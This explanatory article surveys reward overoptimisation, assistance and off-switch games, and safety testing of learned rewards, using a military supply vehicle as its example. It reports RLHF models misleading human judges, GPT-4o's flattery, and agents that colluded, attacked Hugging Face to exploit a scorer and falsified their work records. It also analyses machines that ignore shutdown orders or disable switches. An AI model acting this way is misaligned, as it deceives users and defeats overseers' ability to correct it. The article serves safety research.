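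With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers raises the true score by 0.90, and picking the best of 100 raises it by 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The score changes less smoothly on single prompts. When one prompt asked the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, a small reward model picked the correct answer, a sponge, from 10 answers, but picked a rambling description of a tornado from 100, which the large reward model scored far lower.

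The best-of-n formula has good support, because the researchers chose it using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, and their true scores peaked at almost the same distance.

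These curves describe how a small reward model departs from a large one, so they leave out any differences between the large one and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. The formula that describes the pattern in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons of the answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

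Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

attainable true gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more drift brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. They tested the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak score. For the smallest reward models, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. If the rule holds, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues have not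 yet tested it with human judges or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Training can also exploit the mistakes of human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python code.

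For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to evaluate each program. The evaluators did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

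| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators worked as hard as before, or slightly harder. After RLHF, the reading models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices, and the programming model wrote tangled code that failed the benchmark's tests but passed the evaluators' own. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

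These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages off after a few hundred words. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually could not have worked out the correct answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so training could not reliably reward correct answers.

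Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general votes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the score rose. The language model and the prompts therefore also contributed to the original result.

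They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either, but those judges had other aids. The increases in the table therefore lack independent confirmation. This failure is most likely when neither the policy nor the judge can tell what is correct, because training can then only make the policy more persuasive. An officer who rates the supply vehicle's trips without the rear camera is in the same position as such a judge.

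### The flattering GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and note that this has happened in products trained on their users' reactions. The best-known example is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

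OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The same thing could happen to the supply vehicle if the army added passengers' ratings to the officers' reward model. Suppose the officers' model subtracts 3 points for crossing a field, while passengers rate such trips 4 points higher because they arrive sooner. If passengers' ratings get a tenth of the weight, crossing a field lowers the combined reward by 2.3 points. If they get half, crossing raises it by 0.5 points, and the vehicle will start driving through crops even though no officer has changed their mind about the damage.

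According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's evaluations before release did not detect the problem. OpenAI told testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no specific instructions about flattery. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in A/B tests liked it. Those tests were a poor check because OpenAI had partly trained the model to be liked.

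OpenAI promised to change how it collects feedback, give long-term satisfaction much more weight, and let users control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* also quotes its promise to make personal advice a larger part of its safety work. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate reaction, but people can be satisfied for a long time with bad advice. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, though it is consistent with Anthropic's description of the exploitation of reward models' biases as a known problem in leading models and a contributor to flattery.

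### Agents that pursue the scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they cooperated on ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

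The agents also assumed the scorer would read the records of their work to check how they had obtained each answer, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never used such a check. The agents researched ways to falsify those records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. Engineers who examine only the real scorer may therefore miss exploits aimed at what the agents expect the scorer to do.

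The incident reveals little about human feedback in particular. A program scored the agents during a test, and METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so the incident cannot show whether people's ratings, automatic rewards or something else produced this tendency. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations that would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. For an army, the more immediate concern is that officers may judge a system from logs that the system can alter.

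In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which had learned to exploit rewards in its own training environments also became misaligned in other ways. One proposed remedy is to tell the model during training that exploits are allowed. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, followed up Anthropic's work and agreed with a reader that it was hard to say much about this remedy, because rates of misbehaviour were low and margins of error were wide.

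### Limiting the damage

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping, ending training before the true score falls. At any distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though the learned score was higher with it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning drifts much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. If the rule proposed by Aouad and colleagues holds, an engineer with ten times as many comparisons can raise the allowed KL divergence by about 2.3.

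Stopping well before the peak still captures most of the gain. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 12 answers gives three quarters of the gain from picking the best of 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the formula implies that a policy gets 85% of the peak gain at half the best distance and 61% at twice the best distance. An army that doesn't know where the peak is should therefore err towards stopping early.

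An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. If three of them score an unfamiliar shortcut at 6, 5 and −2, the average is 3. An engineer can instead train the vehicle on the lowest score, so that it avoids trips on which the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. In one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles cannot correct errors that all the models share. If no officer saw the damage behind the vehicle, all three models will overrate the same trips.

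Fresh comparisons deal with the cause more directly, because people judge the behaviour that the policy has moved to. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × ln k to the true score. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would more than double the gain. They had not tested this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh comparisons help only if the people making them can see what went wrong.

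### Noticing the failure

The clearest sign of overoptimisation is a learned score that keeps rising after an independent measure has levelled off or fallen. That measure should come from people who had no part in the training and have more time and information than the raters did. For the supply vehicle, someone could drive out after a random sample of trips and inspect the fields.

Teams should also mix some work known to be wrong into what raters review, and track how often they approve it. Approval alone can mislead, since in Wen and colleagues' study it rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness hardly changed. Teams should investigate testers' vague unease too, even when users are pleased.

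A team can find some warning signs just by counting. While reproducing the original reading experiment, Chandna and colleagues noticed that the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases, so a tally would have revealed a problem before RLHF began. Answers that grow steadily longer are another warning sign. For agents, a team can include a few tasks it knows are impossible, because a passing score on one of them means either the scorer is faulty or the agent has cheated. The team should also keep the logs where the agent cannot change them and check them for attempts to read or alter the scorer.

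Automatic detectors are less dependable. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on models they had trained with ordinary RLHF, and it did little better than guessing. An earlier version had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Questioning a model from the outside can also fail. Anthropic describes a case in which testers without access to a model's internals failed to discover that it had been deliberately trained to exploit reward models' biases.

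## Keeping the system uncertain and open to correction

Someone who notices that a vehicle is exploiting its reward must still be able to stop it. Training on a fixed reward doesn't ensure this, because an interruption only lowers the system's score. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched it off. Since the evidence rarely determines the reward completely, engineers could instead keep the system uncertain about the reward while it runs and use people's interventions to reduce that uncertainty.

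### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world, and each sees the situation and what the other does. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. For the supply vehicle, θ would be the penalties for time and farmland. As in Bayesian IRL, the machine keeps a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Its goal is always to maximise the person's reward, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning learns to bring them coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

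The best pair of policies is hard to find because each player could react to everything that has happened so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker who sees only part of the situation. This decision-maker is an imagined coordinator who does not know θ and gives each player a rule to follow, including what the person should do under each possible θ. With 1,000 vehicle positions and 50 candidate pairs of penalties, the POMDP has 50,000 hidden states, but the machine needs to keep only its current probabilities for the 50 candidates, not the whole history. The problem is still difficult, and it assumes that both players will follow an agreed plan, which the researchers concede is unrealistic for people.

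The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 points and a paperclip 0.49. Acting alone, the person would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02 points, but the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 points less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more.

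The researchers also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. In their example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In the teaching demonstration, the expert visited both good areas. Teaching worked better on every measure, even though the robot used ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which doesn't assume that the demonstrator is teaching. Engineers should therefore expect drivers who know that a vehicle is learning from them to drive differently from usual.

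### The off-switch game

Suppose the supply vehicle finds a shortcut across a dry river bed. The crossing is worth +10 points with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, because it may wreck a village's irrigation channel. An officer knows which is true. The vehicle can cross at once, switch itself off, or propose the crossing and wait for the officer to allow it or switch the vehicle off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this choice for a machine that aims to maximise the person's reward:

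- crossing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching off is worth 0
- deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring gains 6 points because the officer prevents every bad crossing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

If the officer makes the wrong decision with probability e, the vehicle misses some good crossings and makes some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e, which is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If the officer decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and deferring is worth only 0.5, so the vehicle would do better to cross at once. Deferring therefore makes sense only when the vehicle is uncertain and the person's decision carries information. The paper's example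 is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

The gain also disappears as the machine becomes certain. The table gives the same calculation for higher probabilities that the crossing is good.

| Probability that the crossing is good | Crossing at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Deferring pays if the error rate is below |
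|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | never |

For a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

S is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving an action rises with its value. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and the person's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second term is what the machine would lose if something random, such as lightning, overruled it equally often.

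In the paper's simulations, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. In practice, though, too little uncertainty is the more likely fault. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect judge, a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and warns against building such systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. A standard reward model ignores it by giving each trip a single score.

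### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, extend this uncertainty to hand-written rewards. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the places they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward. Suppose an engineer sets penalties of 1 point per hour and 0.80 points per kilometre of farmland, and tests the vehicle on maps that contain only roads and farms. The vehicle then reaches a cemetery. Driving 1 km across it would save an hour, so the written reward, taken literally, favours crossing by 1 point. But a penalty of 10 points per kilometre of cemetery, or a bonus of 10, would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps.

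Knowing this is not enough to change the route. If the penalty and the bonus are equally likely, they average to zero, and a vehicle that maximises expected reward still drives across the graves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. Under that rule, crossing scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the vehicle goes around the graves.

They tested the method on simulated maps of dirt, grass and a target. Lava covered 5% of the test maps but was absent from both the training map and the designer's reward. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that optimised the reward as written, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements of the ground. Both robots did worse when their only information about the ground came from a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and the target. A vehicle that classifies everything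 it sees as road, field or building could have the same difficulty with a cemetery.

Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is staying put, a very uncertain vehicle will try not to move. Typical behaviour from training worked better as a baseline in these tests. The method also avoids unfamiliar things that would turn out to be good, so the vehicle might refuse to use a newly built road. The researchers thought the best remedy would be to ask the designer, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with repeated questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as evidence about one true reward. A transport unit could write one reward for the valley and another for the town.

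### When the model of the person is wrong

The case for deference assumes that the machine's uncertainty covers everything that might be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this assumption fails and a machine ignores orders. The machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In one machine in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the machine scores the risky option at 2 or 54. Both scores are higher than 1, so a faulty machine takes the risky option whatever the person orders.

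This loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, while no game can earn more than 2 points. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty machine gives carrying on a higher score than stopping. Its uncertainty covers what the person wants, but not the formula that contains the error.

Carey then made the machine obey shutdown orders automatically, which raised the best average result to 0.9 points. But the faulty version took a path on which the button did not work whenever such a path led to its goal. Rewarding shutdown heavily made the machines without the fault shut down as well. Compensating the machine for exactly what it would lose by shutting down stopped working once avoiding the button brought even a trivial benefit.

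Leaving out a feature can have a similar effect. If the vehicle's model contains penalties only for hours and farmland, no values for those penalties can explain an order to take the longer of two roads when neither crosses a field. The officer may have heard about an ambush, but the vehicle will treat the order as a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which machines with missing features obeyed less than they should have, while machines with irrelevant extra features obeyed more.

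Milli and colleagues prove that when people sometimes give bad orders, a machine with a correct model does better by inferring what they want than by following every order. Such a machine obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Because models are never fully correct, the researchers advise designers to err towards obedience, for example by including features in the model that may turn out not to matter. A machine that uses one common method of estimating the reward should follow nearly every first order. Frequent early refusals therefore suggest that the model is missing a feature, and the machine should then obey.

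Carey prefers a stop button that doesn't depend on the model. He proposes a small module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The machine would have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. On the supply vehicle, the module could be a relay that cuts power to the wheels when it receives a radio signal. It would work even if the reward were wrong, as long as the vehicle was still in range.

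### When the machine has learned enough

The off-switch game has another weakness even when the model is right. The machine defers because the person knows something it doesn't, and every observation reduces that advantage. Once the machine has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes their dispute with Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might stop deferring even earlier by disabling its switch, learning what it needs, and then deciding for itself.

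This does no harm if the machine has learned the right reward, because people would have nothing to correct, but neither the data nor the usual models of behaviour can guarantee that it has. In the river example, a vehicle that correctly puts the probability of a good crossing at 0.99 loses only 0.2 points by ignoring the officer. If the vehicle's estimate is 0.99 but the true probability is 0.7, it loses 6 points, and the officer's objections will barely affect it because it is already nearly certain.

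Designers also can't solve the problem by adding uncertainty that no observation could reduce, because the machine would maximise the average reward, like the vehicle at the cemetery. Uncertainty can keep a machine open to correction while it is learning, but the machine still needs a stop mechanism that works after it has become confident.

Some researchers look for a different basis for deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a negative result about agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs, in a setting where switching off earns nothing, tampering brings a high reward forever, and some catastrophes earn positive reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that a machine should preserve people's power to reach their own goals. In its toy models, the robot asks for confirmation because it allows for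 human error. It also makes binding commitments about its behaviour so that people can plan better.

### An assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a game in which players place and remove blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change.

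With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because its early blocks were usually wrong. Even the best adjusted version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to plan.

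The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight simulated builders with them. The builders that only maximised reward, including one that chose in a close to noisily rational way, worked much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Those that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to matching people overall, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

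With this simulated builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3%. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When the AssistanceZero assistant built the walls too high and a player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

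This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of possible goals. However, the researchers did not compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, which is hard to apply in this game. They have also only outlined how the approach might work for language models. Minecraft provides an exact score for every block during training, whereas a supply run has no such score. The tests measured how much the assistant helped, so they provide little evidence about whether it would accept being switched off.

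### A person who can answer

An officer supervising a supply vehicle may not be present, see the whole scene or be able to correct a mistake at once, as a Minecraft player can. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the original result requires human feedback to carry no penalty. If waiting for an answer loses c points, deferring at the river is worth 7 − 13e − c. With an officer who is wrong 10% of the time (e = 0.1), waiting is better as long as c is below 4.7. If each minute of delay loses half a point, the officer has about nine minutes to answer. That may be plenty for one vehicle but not for twenty, and people approving strikes may have only seconds. Hurrying is also likely to increase the error rate.

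The officer must also know enough to judge. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits.

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

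All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, a perfectly rational user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1 point. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But allowing a limited exchange of messages sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. In a military system, sending an officer one blurred image from a vehicle may not improve the officer's judgement.

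Another option is to let the machine only recommend. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated reconnaissance task in which a robot learns how a person weighs safety against time and advises whether to send in an armoured robot first. The person makes the decision however confident the robot becomes, but this works only while the two can communicate.

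### When communications are jammed

When jamming prevents the officer from answering, the vehicle loses the option of waiting for the officer's decision, which was worth 7 points. It can still cross at once, worth 1 point, or switch off, worth 0. A vehicle that maximises expected reward will therefore cross, with a 30% chance of wrecking the irrigation channel. The uncertainty that led it to wait for the officer is not enough to make it stop once the officer can't answer.

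If the link works half the time, asking a perfect judge first and crossing when no answer comes is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4 points on average. Asking first and stopping when no answer comes is worth 3.5. The second rule scores half a point less, but it prevents the damage that the first would cause on 15% of trips. An army that considers such damage unacceptable should impose the second rule as a constraint, because a system that maximises expected reward would cross.

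Stopping isn't always safe. The off-switch game sets the value of switching off at 0, but a vehicle that stops on an exposed road may be destroyed, and one carrying blood may arrive too late. A rule to stop whenever the signal fails also lets an enemy halt a convoy with a jammer. Planners therefore need to choose a fallback for each stretch of road before the vehicle leaves, such as returning the way it came or continuing only on roads an officer has already approved. The fallback should be fixed and known to the crews so that they can work out where a vehicle will be if it loses contact.

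The learning software also has to record when the link was down. Suppose the link is jammed during a crossing, but the software assumes that an officer who is right 90% of the time was watching, and it treats the lack of a stop order as approval. That one crossing would raise its estimate of the probability that such crossings are good from 70% to about 95%, although nobody had seen the crossing. When communications returned, the vehicle would have much less reason to ask the officer about similar crossings.

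## Testing a learned reward for safety-critical use

A vehicle that has lost its radio link can act only on the reward it has already learned, so the army needs to find the faults in that reward before the vehicle leaves. This is hardest in safety-critical settings, where errors are rare, severe and irreversible. A navigation app can be corrected after it picks a slow road, but correcting a supply vehicle after it drives into a flooded ford won't help the wounded soldiers on board. One such failure in ten thousand trips also barely changes the vehicle's average score. Military vehicles also face distribution shift, a difference between the situations in their training data and those they meet in use.

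### The hazard nobody demonstrates

Suppose an army trains a vehicle on recordings of its drivers in a dry valley, then sends it to a valley with standing water. Maximum entropy IRL adjusts each feature's weight by comparing observed and expected feature counts. In the dry valley, both counts are zero for water, so the weight on water stays at its initial value. If the first valley had contained ponds and the drivers had steered around them, the model would have predicted some trips through water, and the gap between the two counts would have lowered the weight. The algorithm can therefore learn from hazards that drivers avoid, but only if those hazards lie where the model predicts the vehicle will go.

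A starting weight of zero can make a vehicle prefer water to grass. If the drivers stayed on roads, the algorithm gives grass a negative weight, so water left at zero scores higher. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth and the US Army Research Laboratory, reproduced this fault with mud and tried to correct it in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021).

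Their method is a form of Bayesian IRL. Each terrain's weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 possible rewards for three terrains. The method then measures the spread of the probable weights for each terrain on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (every value equally likely). If the spread reaches a cut-off, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it gets the average of the probable weights.

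In a simulated village, a person drove a robot by remote control, almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The researchers trained three rewards on recordings of this driving and ran each one five times on three routes with mud. Two of the rewards were Bayesian, one starting with no preference among terrains and the other with an informed prior that favoured some terrains over others.

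| Method | Weight on grass | Weight on mud | Weight on asphalt | Share of each route spent in mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | −0.30 | 0 | 0.57 | 31%, 17%, 90% |
| Bayesian, no preference | −0.26 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 21%, 0%, 0% |
| Bayesian, informed prior | −0.69 | −1.25 | 1.00 | 6%, 0%, 0% |

Avoiding mud made the second route over 60% longer. On the other two, the informed version did not produce significantly longer routes than maximum entropy IRL.

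The improvement is large, but the rule for uncertain terrain didn't produce it. The cut-off was 0.99 and the spread for mud never exceeded 0.981, so both Bayesian versions used the average weight. The demonstrations contained no evidence about mud, so that average came mostly from the values the researchers had allowed, whose mean is −0.5. The experiment therefore supports penalising unknown terrain from the start more than it supports measuring uncertainty. Lowering the cut-off to 0.95 would have triggered the rule, but the version with no preference would then have given grass and mud the same weight of −2.

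The method also needs a separate, correct label for the hazard. The simulator gave mud its own category and identified every patch of terrain correctly. If a camera system classified mud as road, the mud would get the weight for road, however cautious the reward was about mud.

*Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea on a real all-terrain vehicle. The researchers trained 16 neural networks on about an hour of human driving. Each network scored every patch of ground, with higher scores for ground the vehicle should avoid. A neutral setting used the average of the 16 scores, while a cautious one used the average of the highest tenth. On a 1.6 km course, a safety driver intervened seven times with a conventional obstacle map, three times with the neutral setting and four times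 with the cautious one. With the cautious setting, the vehicle also drove around grass that it crossed with the other two systems.

These counts come from single runs. If the obstacle map and the neutral setting were equally good, a split of seven to three or more uneven would still occur about a third of the time. Triest and colleagues also leave open how cautious the vehicle should be.

### Learning constraints

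An urgent enough delivery can outweigh any penalty, so some hazards need a constraint, a limit that the system may not cross no matter how much reward it would gain. Engineers can write down the constraints they know about, and researchers have developed ways to infer others from behaviour.

When people pass up an option that would have earned more reward, this is evidence that the option may involve something forbidden. Suppose drivers care only about speed and lose 1 point for each hour of travel, and an experienced driver always takes the two-hour route A instead of the one-hour route B. Route B would have scored one point higher, so if the driver was doing as well as the rules allowed, something on route B must be forbidden.

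*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proves the general result by contradiction. If a more profitable alternative broke no constraint, the driver could have chosen it and then taken the best allowed route from there, so the recorded trip would not have been the best one allowed, as the proof assumes. The comparison has to include the rest of the journey, because otherwise a fast track leading to a dead end would look profitable.

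The proof does not show which part of route B is forbidden, and it could be the farmland, a bridge or a village. If the driver crosses the same bridge on other trips, the engineer can rule the bridge out. If the driver never uses another shortcut that crosses farmland, the farmland is more likely to be the forbidden part. But if the driver merely dislikes damaging crops, or has never heard of route B, the engineer will infer a rule that doesn't exist. The method would not apply to the driver from earlier sections, who took route B on two trips in ten, because it assumes every demonstration respects the constraints.

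Zhang and colleagues look for options the demonstrator did not use, without requiring any dangerous driving. They use the safe recordings to learn a model of how the machine moves, make small changes to the demonstrator's actions in that model, and keep the altered trips that would have earned more reward. A neural network then learns to mark these trips as forbidden. The proof guarantees only that each trip breaks a constraint at some point, but training raises the network's average score over the whole trip, so the network may also mark harmless parts as forbidden.

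*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, which learns from demonstrations without trying to recover the constraints. It estimates how likely each state is to be among those that people demonstrated, and discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state above a comparable demonstrated one. When driving, for example, the learner is then less likely to prefer an unexplored shortcut to the roads people drove. The learner still practises by trial and error, so it needs a simulator where breaking a rule does no harm.

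Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost from comparisons and from labels that mark each trip as safe or unsafe. They argue that the standard Bradley-Terry model underestimates the cost of rare disasters. Suppose one trip in 100 wrecks an irrigation channel, with a cost of 500 points, and the other trips have a cost of zero. The true average is 5 points per trip. Officers always prefer the harmless trips, and a model that gives the bad trip a cost of only 5 points already predicts that preference with over 99% probability. Further training therefore does little to raise the figure, and the model's average cost is 0.05 points per trip. If the limit is 1 point per trip, the vehicle appears to be well within it when the true average is five times the limit.

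Their remedy requires unsafe trips to score above the safety threshold by a margin. During training, they adjust the margin so that the share of trips the model classifies as unsafe moves closer to the share that people labelled unsafe. In their tests, too large a margin made the robots overcautious.

| Method | Evidence | Main assumptions | Results in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
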